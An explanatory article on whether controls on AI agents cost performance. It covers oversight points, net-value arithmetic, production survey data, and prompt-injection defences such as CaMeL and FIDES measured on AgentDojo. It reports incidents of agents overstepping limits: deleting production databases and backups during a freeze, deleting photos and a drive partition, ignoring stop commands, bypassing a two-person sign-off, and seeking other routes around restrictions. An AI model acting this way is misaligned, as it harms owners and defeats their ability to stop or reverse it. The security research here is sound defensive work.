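# Controllability and performance in deployed AI agents

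## What controllability and performance mean for an AI agent

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through another program and uses the result to choose the next one, until it judges the task complete. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns text, an agent edits files, sends emails, runs commands and spends money, sometimes many steps after a person last checked on it. Each such action is a *tool call*. The *harness*, which some writers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that runs these calls, manages the model's working text and enforces permissions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count four parts in any agent: the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the task. Changing the harness alone can change what the agent achieves, and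 most controls on agents are part of the harness.

*Controllability* is how far people can limit, steer, stop, reconstruct and reverse what an agent does. *Performance* is what the agent achieves on some stated measure. People who build, buy and regulate agents disagree about whether control lowers performance, is part of performance, or is what makes an agent usable. Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from using both words loosely.

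### Where a person can act on a task

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a desktop. The agent lists the files, opens a few to see what they are, creates folders, moves things into them and deletes what look like duplicates. The owner can intervene at five points.

Before the agent starts, the owner can set its *scope*, the actions it has authority to take. If the harness offers a tool for moving files but none for deleting them, the agent cannot delete files through its tools, whatever the model outputs. A written instruction not to delete anything is much weaker, because it works only if the model follows it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 695 publicly reported incidents. In one of them, a Replit coding agent deleted a founder's production database during an explicit freeze on changes.

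Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, tested the same weakness on a larger scale. They gave 900 high-risk tasks, each with a restriction, to an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's computer. The agent continued along the restricted path in 63% of tasks, and in 58 or 59% with safety add-ons installed. It often acknowledged the restriction and then looked for another route. The researchers drew many of their candidate tasks from jailbreak prompts, so the 63% figure combines accepting harmful requests with ignoring restrictions and can't be used to estimate how often an agent disobeys an ordinary owner.

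The owner can approve single steps while the agent works. The harness shows a *permission prompt* ("delete these 40 files?") and waits for an answer. Each prompt takes time, and people who see many of them stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Other parts of the task can continue during the wait. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a harness that traces which steps depend on the held action and continues with the rest, so the agent could keep sorting screenshots while an action on an old folder awaits approval.

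The owner can also interrupt the agent. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) separates interruption, which pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, in which the user takes direct control of the work. Either way, someone has to decide in advance whether to abort a half-finished action, let the current step finish, or roll it back. The owner also needs enough time to interrupt. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, an OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting a Gmail inbox, and repeated stop commands did not halt it.

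After an agent has acted, its owner can trace what it did from the *action log*, the stored record of tool calls and their results. One user who asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to clean up a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with roughly 15 years of family photographs disappeared. With a log, the owner could have identified the command that removed the folder. Recovering the photographs depends on whether the agent's actions are reversible, and some actions, such as sending an email, are not. Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. It used a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed.

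Wang and colleagues conclude from such cases that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. Their counts cover only failures that reached the press or a public database, so they don't measure how often agents fail. The cases do support the narrower point about setup, since an owner using the same model is much better able to undo a deletion if the setup includes a recycle bin.

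*Oversight* is the use of these means to approve, monitor, interrupt and review what an agent does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, a stop button provides no effective oversight if nobody is watching the agent, although it does make the agent more controllable.

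Definitions can also partly settle whether control reduces performance. For Li and colleagues, a controllable system yields to explicit signals at runtime "while preserving ordinary utility when such signals are absent". A control that slowed the agent even without such signals would not qualify, so the definition rules out one kind of performance loss. By contrast, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe agents as systems that pursue complex goals with only limited or intermittent human oversight, so more supervision makes a system less of an agent. The definition of controllability used here has no performance condition, which leaves open whether control reduces performance.

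### Three measures of performance

A *benchmark score* is the share of a fixed set of test tasks that an agent completes, usually judged by an automatic check of the end state. For the desktop, the check might be whether every remaining file is in a sensible folder. An agent that had deleted the photographs could pass unless the check also covered them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average success rates because a harmless formatting error and a deleted file each count as one failure.

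*Output at work* is what an agent gets done in actual use, such as support tickets closed, code merged or hours saved. It depends on the agent and also on people, who choose which tasks to hand over and how often. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agent developers largely measure success by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as separate from the quality of the system.

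*Value net of harm and supervision* is the worth of the completed work minus the effort of supervising the agent and the damage it does. It is the hardest of the three to measure and the one that users' complaints seem to be about. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to sort 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw by what the writer cared about and whether the agent had met that concern. The agent had met it in 67.7% of posts that reported an outcome about getting the task done, 34.7% of those about a burden on money or other resources, and 10.7% of those about exposure to risk. Reddit posters are not a representative sample of users, and people who write about risk have usually been alarmed by something, which partly explains the 10.7% figure. Still, a completion score would have measured only the outcome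 on which the agent did well.

A control can look useless on one measure and valuable on another. Zhu and Cai distinguish three ways an agent can be better: it can choose its actions more competently, reach more tools, or give more assurance that its actions are authorised, checked and recoverable. Most benchmarks measure how competently an agent chooses its actions, so they can miss the assurance that most controls add.

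### Three claims about control and performance

The *trade-off claim* is that, for a given model and task, more control means less output, because restrictions remove some ways of finishing the task and checks take time. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) expresses this as a cost formula in which a decision passed to a person costs more than one the agent makes alone, so letting the agent make more decisions saves money but also lets more errors through. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a less obvious version, in which agents may coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people cannot read. Keeping their messages readable would then make them less efficient. Li and colleagues argue for control but acknowledge that it can block harmless actions and call people in unnecessarily.

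An experiment would count against the trade-off claim if it added a control to a model and the model then completed at least as many of the same tasks as before. This could happen because a control such as removing tools also leaves an agent fewer ways to go wrong.

According to the *component claim*, staying in scope and stopping when told are part of doing a task well. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs near him, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. Operator did the task if the task was to get eggs, but if it was only to find them, Operator failed by buying them.

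The dispute is partly about definitions, which no experiment can refute. In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) defines reliability to include bounded sequences of actions, auditability and human-override paths, so controllability is part of reliability by definition. Rabanser and colleagues also measure compliance with constraints as a dimension of reliability, but they exclude it from their overall score.

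The component claim can still be tested by checking whether the two abilities go together. If agents that respect limits better also finish fewer of the tasks that the limits allow, then scope-keeping is a separate skill that competes with completion. The claim would also be weakened if people who set tasks were content with out-of-scope results once they knew everything the agent did. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models and found that the most capable ones from each provider had the highest compliance scores. This supports the claim only weakly, because their closer look at violations used 26 customer-service tasks, a language model did the judging, and developers may have trained newer models for compliance separately.

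The *precondition claim*, which is more about people than agents, is that control lets people delegate more, so total output rises even if each task goes a little slower. Rabanser and colleagues observe that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They also observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Production teams' preference for tightly bounded agents would also fit the claim. Zhu and Cai turn the idea into a rule they call "justified delegation", under which an agent's scope is widened only where there is evidence of bounded authority, failure detection and safe recovery. They do not claim to have found that delegation grows this way in practice.

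The precondition claim would be wrong if people with better controls delegated no more than before, or if they delegated more and got less out of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) shows how the second could happen even among perfectly rational people. In its mathematical model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how thoroughly to check the result. Worker and employer weigh success, failure and effort differently, so delegation can benefit the worker while the employer loses. For some workers, getting better at checking leads them to delegate too much, and the quality of their work falls. This result is theoretical, and how common such workers are is an empirical question, but it shows that people can delegate more without getting more done.

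All three claims can be true at once because they apply at different levels. A prompt before a deletion slows down that one action (trade-off). The tidied desktop is a better piece of work if the photographs are still on it (component). An owner who knows that the agent will delete nothing without approval may let it work on the whole disk (precondition). The delay caused by the prompt is not evidence against the precondition claim, because that claim is about the whole deployment rather than a single action.

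### A formula for net value

The costs and benefits of a control fit into one line. The net value of a task is

p·v − r − h(1 − c)L

where *p* is the completion rate, *v* the value of a completed task, *r* the cost of supervising it, *h* the rate of harmful actions per task, *c* the share of those that someone or something catches in time, and *L* the loss from one that gets through. A control usually lowers *p* a little and raises *r*. In return it raises *c*, or lowers *h* by taking dangerous tools away.

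In an invented example, a completed task is worth $100. A new approval step lowers the completion rate from 0.90 to 0.85, which costs $5 a task, and adds $2 a task in supervision, for a total of $7. Harmful actions occur in 1% of tasks, and reviewers catch 80% of them with the step and none without it. If L is the loss from one harmful action, the step saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × L, or 0.008L, per task, so it pays for itself only if L exceeds $875. The table uses a supervision cost of $5 a task before the step is added.

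| Loss from one harmful action | Net value without the step | Net value with the step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $80 | $77 | −$3 |
| $875 | $76.25 | $76.25 | $0 |
| $5,000 | $35 | $68 | +$33 |

On a benchmark that records only completion, the approval step is a five-point loss in every row.

The threshold is very sensitive to its inputs. If reviewers catch 40% of harmful actions instead of 80%, L has to exceed $1,750. If harmful actions occur in one task in a thousand, L has to exceed $8,750. The catch rate, *c*, may be the input people most often assume rather than measure. *READY or Not* (2026) recalculates whether enterprise agents meet reliability targets under different assumptions about how often human review succeeds. Raising the assumed rate from 80% to 85%, with the agents' recorded runs unchanged, increased the number of qualifying results from 318 to 472 out of 496.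 Supervision cost, *r*, is also hard to pin down. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) notes that a reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less capacity left for the fragile one, so the true *r* includes the cost of whatever went unchecked elsewhere.

A related formula in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the share of an agent's actions that a person should review. If errors do not spread, the person should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of a review, and none otherwise. If errors do spread, because later actions build on earlier unreviewed ones, reviewing only some actions can be best. With one assumed rate of spread, the person should review about a fifth of the actions when the expected harm per action is about a third of the review cost, and about nine-tenths when it is 0.8 of the review cost. Reviewed actions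 carry no remaining harm in this formula, which amounts to setting *c* at 1. Real reviewers miss things, so their reviews are worth correspondingly less.

The precondition claim becomes relevant when net value per task is multiplied by the number of tasks. At L = $500, the approval step lowers net value by $3 a task, so 100 tasks bring in $7,700 with it and $8,000 without it. But if the step makes the owner comfortable enough to delegate 104 tasks instead of 100, the total with the step is $8,008, so a 4% rise in delegation cancels the loss. The formula does not cover whether people would respond even that much.

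It also fails to distinguish rare disasters from frequent small losses, because it works with averages. A 1% chance of losing $5,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $50 million both average $50 a task, but a small firm would survive only the $5,000 loss. The rare loss is also hard to detect in testing, since a trial of 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of not showing it. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among agents, with most failures benign and a few catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for the same reason, and treat any deterioration in it as a hard constraint. For irreversible harm, it seems better to set a limit first and then compare net values only among the set-ups that stay within it.

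The value of *L* also depends on whose losses are counted. An operator using the formula for their own deployment will naturally enter their own. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro bypassed a two-person sign-off and took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours, many of the people cut off had never used the agent. An operator who leaves such people out can calculate a positive net value for a deployment that does more harm than good.

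## Why production teams keep their agents on short workflows

A company that deploys an agent has to decide how much the agent may do alone, usually before anyone knows how often it will make mistakes. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied people who had made that decision. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey with 306 valid responses. Their main results use the 86 responses about systems in production or in pilot, meaning a limited release to a controlled group of users. Most respondents were engineers, and their agents did jobs such as processing insurance claims, diagnosing outages and migrating code.

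The four headline results come from different groups, because every survey question was optional and one result comes from the interviews.

| Result | Basis | What the answer covers |
|---|---|---|
| 68% run at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 60 survey responses | Steps the agent can run until it needs user input |
| 74% use human evaluation | 31 survey responses | All methods now in use, with several answers allowed |
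| 70% use off-the-shelf models | 20 interviews | Models that the team has not trained further |
| 66% accept response times of minutes or more | 53 survey responses | The longest acceptable wait for a final result |

With 60 responses, the 68% figure has a sampling error of about plus or minus 12 percentage points. The survey question also doesn't distinguish a limit on steps from a task that needs few steps, so an agent that answers an employee's question in three steps and waits for the next one counts the same as one that its harness halts after three. Interviewed teams did describe intentional limits, but their reasons included latency as well as complex problems and unpredictable planning. A low step count is therefore only a rough sign of how tightly a team controls its agent.

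Pan and colleagues describe the 74% as depending primarily on human evaluation, but their survey question can't show which method was primary. Respondents could select every method they used, and 52% selected a language model acting as judge. The interviews are better evidence for the claim, since every team that used a model as judge also had people check the output. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, surveyed 1,340 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering* and found a similar mix, with 59.8% using human review and 53.3% using model judges.

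Practitioners' main difficulty appears to be reliability. When asked to rank five categories by importance for development and deployment, 11 people (38%) put "core technical performance" first, a category that combines reliability with scalability, speed and computing resources. Only one (3%) chose transparency and governance. In LangChain's larger sample, about a third named quality, including accuracy and consistency, as the main barrier to production. Teams seem to add controls mainly to get correct output, since governance would probably rank higher if their main aim were to satisfy auditors.

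### How a bounded workflow helps

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used a bounded workflow, in which people fix the stages in advance and the agent works only within them. Some of these workflows were long, with more than 20 subtasks.

One anonymised case is an insurance claims agent that always looks up the coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each stage but can't change its purpose. The team can test the coverage lookup on its own against known answers, and when a claim goes wrong, they can look for the first stage with a bad result. This matters because ordinary feedback is slow, and the team may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's care. A second model also scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence responses and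 a random sample of the rest.

Another agent diagnoses outages. It can read information about production systems but not change them, so it writes bug reports and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. The team also placed its own software layer between the agent and the production tools to hide the tools' internal workings. A wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time, but it does not take a service down unless the engineer acts on it.

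Only one of the 20 teams let its agent explore freely. That agent moves code to newer versions of Spark, a data-processing system. It works in a mirrored copy of the real environment, and its changes go into the live code only after they pass automated tests. Such fast checks are unusual outside coding, which suggests that other teams use short steps and human review partly because they lack them. The lack of checks can't be the whole explanation, because other interviewed teams had sandboxes and rule-based checks and still kept their agents on a fixed path.

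Much of the security in these systems comes from the same restrictions. Six teams made their agents read-only. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the person using it, but found that the agent could bypass those limits when tools or documents had conflicting permissions. Read-only access does not stop an agent from disclosing what it reads, and 69% of surveyed systems retrieve confidential data.

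Checking an agent's work every few steps can reduce the total work it has to do. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) gives the standard formula: if each of *n* dependent steps succeeds independently with probability *p*, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. Suppose a person checks the result at the end, always spots an error, and has the agent start again after each failure. On average, the agent will run 56 steps and the person will do 2.8 reviews. If the person instead checks after every five steps and has the agent redo only the faulty block, the agent runs about 26 steps and the person does 5.2 shorter reviews. Checking every five steps therefore takes less than half as much agent work but interrupts the person nearly twice as often. Real reviewers miss some errors, so both approaches do worse in practice.

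Model upgrades are another reason to prefer methods a team can inspect and repair. One reason interviewed teams avoided further training of models was that they would have to repeat it when the provider changed the model. Such changes are frequent. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025*, a vendor's survey, 70% of regulated enterprises and 41% of unregulated ones updated their agent software at least every three months. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, based on usage data from the monitoring company's own customers, warns that the same prompts, tools and workflows can produce different results on another model. In March 2026, 22% of those customers still used GPT-4o, about as many as used much newer models.

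After a model upgrade, a team with fixed stages can rerun each stage's tests and find the stage that broke. An agent that plans freely may take different steps with the new model, so the old tests may cover steps it no longer takes. Pan and colleagues did not measure this advantage of fixed stages. It is an inference, because their evidence on upgrades concerns further training.

### Capability given up or reliability gained

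Pan and colleagues conclude that practitioners "deliberately trade-off additional agent capability for production reliability". This is a trade-off between controllability and performance if performance means how much an agent can do without help. An agent that must stop after ten steps can't finish a forty-step task alone, so it does less than the same model could without the limit.

The same paper also supports the component claim. Pan and colleagues define reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a given period in a given environment, and they list it under "core technical performance". If reliability counts as performance, a limit that prevents failures improves performance. An insurance agent that chose its own stages might handle unusual claims that the fixed order can't, but it might also skip the medical review. Whether the fixed order makes the agent worse depends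 on whether performance means the range of claims it can attempt or the share it handles correctly.

Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a separate dimension of progress and recommend requiring more of it as an agent's autonomy increases. On this view, a step limit might not make an agent any more reliable, but it might lower the reliability the agent needs, because a person is there to catch its errors. That is closer to the precondition claim. It also matches Pan and colleagues' explanation that agents reach production while reliability remains unsolved because teams restrict what the agents can do and where.

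Control also causes little disruption in many of these deployments, because nobody is waiting for an immediate answer. Interviewees said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than giving the job to a colleague. Seven of the 20 cases involve human review with relaxed timing, and five run in the background. The 66% who accept minutes or more appear to include the 17% who had set no time limit yet, so that figure probably overstates how many teams have decided that waiting is acceptable. Delay was a constant problem for the two interviewed teams building voice agents. The same control would be much more disruptive there, because a caller won't wait while someone approves the next sentence.

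### What the sample leaves out

None of this shows that the limits caused the agents to succeed, because nobody ran a version with fewer limits for comparison. Only 39% of survey respondents had compared their agent with even a non-agent alternative, such as existing software or human staff.

8th Light's *Production is the New Prototype*, a set of conference notes, describes a team that stops its agents after a fixed number of steps because this often gives better results than letting them continue. This anecdote is the nearest thing to a comparison of agents with and without a step limit. If a controlled test showed the same result, it would be evidence against the trade-off claim for those tasks.

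Pan and colleagues also left abandoned projects out of the sample because they wanted to learn from agents that work. If most abandoned agents also ran ten steps or fewer, short workflows would not explain why the others lasted. The full survey of 89 responses allows a partial comparison because it adds prototypes and research systems. Agents in this larger group run more steps before they need a person. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that teams settle on tighter limits as they move towards deployment. But they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time, so it could equally be that long-running agents fail to reach production, or that researchers build them with no plan to deploy them.

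It would also be risky to treat either the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed or those who answered their survey as typical of companies that use agents. The researchers recruited them at Berkeley events, at a meetup on agents in production, and through professional networks and social media. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams belonged to late-stage or mature organisations, which have more to lose from a public failure than a start-up does. Most of the interviewed teams (17 of 20) had written their own agent software, whereas 61% of survey respondents used a third-party framework.

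### Whether the limits have loosened

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) argues that teams limit workflow length because models are not yet reliable enough for long autonomous runs. If so, teams should loosen the limits as models improve. Pan and colleagues, however, think human checkpoints may last as a deliberate part of the design.

The arithmetic above gives some support to the first prediction. At 99% reliability per step, checking a 20-step task only at the end takes about 24 agent steps and 1.2 reviews on average. Checking every five steps takes about 21 agent steps and 4.2 reviews. The frequent checks now save only three or four steps and add three reviews, so a team that cares only about finishing the task would drop most of them. A team worried about an irreversible action in the third step would keep them, because restarting the task does not undo the damage.

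Company studies from 2026 still find agents tightly bounded. *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) rated the most advanced production practice at each of 12 companies from 0 to 5. Seven were at Level 1, four at Level 2 and one at Level 3. The Level 2 companies gave agents bounded tasks such as code review and log analysis, and people, tests or other safeguards checked the output before it went further. None of the four reported an agent completing a whole pipeline stage by itself. Companies had capable agents available, but whether they used them in production depended on whether they could bound the agents' output and access to information well enough. Twelve companies are too few to show a trend, but the explanation agrees with what Pan and colleagues heard a year earlier.

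Datadog's usage data, which don't depend on what people say about their own systems, show that 59% of agent requests made a single service call and 18% made three or more. Datadog interprets this as evidence that most agents are still built as one program instead of several cooperating ones. The data provide little evidence about step limits, because how an agent is built is a separate matter from how many steps it takes before a person steps in.

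Other products already run with much less supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, found six enterprise platforms whose agents can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, then carry out the task with no person involved. Browser agents also offered few chances to intervene midway. The index records what products allow, and a customer may still add approval steps. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a study of eleven teams at one software organisation, 32 of 33 respondents said that their agent could take actions such as editing files or running commands, but the question also left open how much people supervised those actions.

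Limits on agents may be loosening fastest in coding, since Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, is working autonomously for longer. Elsewhere, the cost of reviewers also pushes companies to loosen limits. In TechTarget's *Controlling AI models is harder than building them*, the Gartner analyst Tori Paulman calls a "human approval factory" an expensive bottleneck that keeps people from more valuable work. Regulated companies may be moving the other way. In Cleanlab's survey, 42% of them planned to add oversight features such as approvals, compared with 16% of unregulated companies.

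None of these studies repeats Pan and colleagues' question about steps, so there is no direct measure of change since 2025. Researchers repeating it would also need to ask what happens when the agent stops. Wang and colleagues observe that practitioners often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the finished result. A ten-step limit lies between the two, and how much control it provides depends on what the person can see and change at that point.

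## What limits on tools and data cost in completed tasks

Pan and colleagues found that agents in production run under tight limits, but nobody had run the same agents with fewer limits. Security researchers have made that comparison on test tasks, and their papers are the most direct evidence for the trade-off claim. They want to stop *prompt injection*, in which an agent reads an email, file or web page and treats text in it as instructions from its user. Training a model to ignore such text helps but doesn't guarantee that it will, so they build harnesses whose limits hold whatever the model outputs.

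Most of them use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack.

### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) fixes the agent's plan at the start. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a program that sets out every tool call, with branches where the next step depends on something unknown. An interpreter then runs the program. When a step needs information from an email, a second model, which has no tools, extracts it and the interpreter stores it in a variable. The planning model never sees the email, so nothing written there can add a step to the plan, though false information can still send the agent down the wrong branch.

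This design is difficult because the planner has to foresee everything that could happen. That is manageable on AgentDojo, where Foerster and colleagues counted an average of about five tool calls and four branches per plan. They then adapted the design to OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice, where an agent normally looks at the screen before each action. Plans there averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used. Under this limit, frontier models kept at most 57% of their usual performance, while some smaller open models improved by up to 19%.

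Long tasks are a poor fit for the same reason. *Twin Agent* (2026) gives the example of software engineering, where an agent has to look at feedback repeatedly and change its approach. *Kaer* (2026) lets the agent repair its plan partway through, but only if the repair satisfies the same security policies as the original plan.

### Tracking where data came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which lets the model choose one action at a time. The harness labels each piece of data to show whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both pieces may read it. The agent's working text also has a label, which covers everything the model has seen so far.

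Before each tool call, the harness checks these labels against a rule for that tool. For example, a bank transfer goes ahead only if nothing untrusted could have influenced it. With rules alone, opening one stranger's email would block most consequential actions for the rest of the task. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text into a variable before the model sees it. The model can pass the variable to a tool, have a separate model without tools process it, or open it, which labels the model's working text as untrusted.

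Suppose a user asks the agent to send the top three emails in their inbox to a colleague on Slack. The agent fetches the emails, receives them as three variables, and calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name from the user's request and the variables as the message. The emails' contents didn't affect the decision to send or the choice of recipient, so the rule allows the call and the agent completes the task. If the user asked for a summary, the agent would need one extra call to the separate model.

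In several tasks in AgentDojo's banking setting, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The agent has to open the file to know what to do, but opening it makes the working text untrusted, so the harness blocks the payment and the bill goes unpaid. Costa and colleagues consider this the intended behavior, since the labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

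### The loss with GPT-4o

Costa and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo without attacks, five times in each configuration. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. The last column is the share of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. The averages weight the four settings equally.

| Setting | No limits | Rules only | FIDES, rules off | FIDES, rules on | Tasks that depend on what the agent reads |
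|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 63.5 | 59.0 | 5.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 65.0 | 52.5 | 43.8 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 63.8 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Average | 84.3 | 41.9 | 60.6 | 50.0 | |

Adding the rules to an ordinary agent halves its completion rate. FIDES does somewhat better, but its completion rate is still 34 percentage points lower than that of the agent with no limits. This is strong evidence for a trade-off between controllability and performance, at least for this model.

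However, GPT-4o lost 24 of those 34 points before the rules blocked anything, because it confused variable names and often failed to use the separate model when it should have. With the same setup and the rules off, o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, lost only 6.3 points. The rules themselves caused a smaller loss, which was largest in banking and Slack, where the agent most often has to read something before it can know what to do.

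Combining the two designs can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (2026) adds data tracking to an agent that plans first, and completion on AgentDojo falls from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs stopped before execution, typically because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that accepts only trusted input.

The drop in completed tasks also depends heavily on which limit on tools is used. *The Same Zero* (2026) compares several defences on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using one model and 576 runs for each. The undefended agent completed 86.6% of tasks. A gate that checks actions before they run lowered this by about 7 points, to 79.7%. A filter that guesses at the start which tools the task will need, and removes the others, lowered it by about 62 points, to 25.0%.

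### Whether newer models lose less

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, report that designs such as CaMeL and FIDES reduce the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They think the comparison is unfair because the limited agent cannot ask a person for permission, while in practice people would want to approve many of the unlimited agent's actions.

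The agent Prudentia uses the FIDES rules but tells the model what they are. The model must justify opening a variable before it does so, and it can ask the user to vouch for data. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

The next table shows the percentage of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed. The two limited agents had no human approvals.

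| Model | No limits | FIDES | Prudentia |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.2 | 50.3 | 42.5 |
| o3-mini | 62.5 | 50.1 | 59.1 |
| o4-mini | 70.1 | 53.2 | 59.4 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 72.7 |

The better of the two limited agents is 22 points behind the unlimited one with GPT-4o, but no longer behind with GPT-5. The limits could still be reducing completion on GPT-5, because Prudentia's planning instructions may help the model in ways unrelated to security. Prudentia on GPT-5 completed 80.0% of tasks with unlimited approvals and about 7 points less without approvals. For FIDES on GPT-5, the difference is 22 points. Telling the model the rules therefore seems to remove about two-thirds of the loss, provided the model is good enough to use the information. GPT-4o did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES.

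The extra computation can multiply the cost of a task, but the amounts are small. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that Prudentia on GPT-4o costs between 3.9 and 6.3 cents a task, roughly four to ten times as much as the same model with rules but no variables. It also takes about twice as many turns. They had not tried to reduce the cost, and they did not record how long tasks took. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) measures planning for 1,091 harmless web tasks under a different form of isolation. The cost per task roughly doubled, but the median increase was only $0.0023. Planning time rose by a larger factor, mainly because the system made its model calls one after another. For most office work, the delay would probably matter more than the added cost.

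*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests the most recent models. It runs browser agents on five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, with 56 harmless tasks on 28 linked websites built for the study. The paper's data-tracking agent completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of tasks, depending on the model. On two of the five models, it had the highest completion rate of any configuration, including the agent with no defence. This was partly because the provider's safety filters refused some tasks when passwords or suspicious messages were visible to the model, and hiding that material avoided some of the refusals.

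These completion rates depend partly on extra work by users and website operators. The SPIDES agent needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the experiment assumed a person who can always tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The agent also relied on labels that website operators would have to add and maintain.

The results suggest that the loss in completed tasks has shrunk most where the user's request already determines what the agent should do. Stronger models make fewer mistakes with hidden data, and those mistakes accounted for the larger part of the loss with GPT-4o. The loss remains where outside material has to determine the next action, as with the bill, because even a better model isn't allowed to act on untrusted text. Those tasks can still be completed if a person approves the action or the operator loosens the rule.

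Better system design may reduce the remaining loss in completed tasks. *APPA* (2026) replaces flat refusals with ways for the agent to recover, and reports completion rates of 64.2% to 91% on its own tests. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) models what happens when several agents share the work. Giving the sensitive tools only to particular agents reduces the loss by keeping untrusted data from affecting everything else. But the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents.

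### What a completion rate leaves out

All the completion rates in the two tables come from runs without attacks, where a security limit has drawbacks but no benefits. Costa and colleagues also ran attacks, and counted 152 successes against the ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its rules on. These counts don't measure how much an operator would lose from a successful attack or how often one would happen outside a test, so completion rates supply only one term of the net-value formula.

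Limits on tools and data can raise task completion when hostile text is present. Kolluri and colleagues tested this on WASP, a benchmark in which an agent must comment or upvote on a site where someone has planted misleading instructions. Across four models and two sites, Prudentia completed more tasks than the ordinary agent in seven of the eight combinations and the same number in the eighth, and it needed no approvals. The planted text often confused the ordinary agent but never reached Prudentia's planning model. These results are close to the best case for such a limit, because the tasks were very simple and none required the agent to read untrusted text to decide what to do. They still support the component claim, since the control helped the agent finish its tasks.

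*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which agents often delivered correct work but also did something unauthorised, which a completion score would miss. Completion scores also give limited agents some undeserved credit. For example, one AgentDojo task asks for a password change if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES passed without reading the transaction descriptions, because GPT-4o treated a large amount as suspicious and changed the password.

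Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that data-flow limits don't address ordinary mistakes either. If an owner asks an agent to tidy a desktop and it mistakes a folder of family photographs for clutter, the rules would probably allow the agent to delete it, because nothing untrusted influenced the decision.

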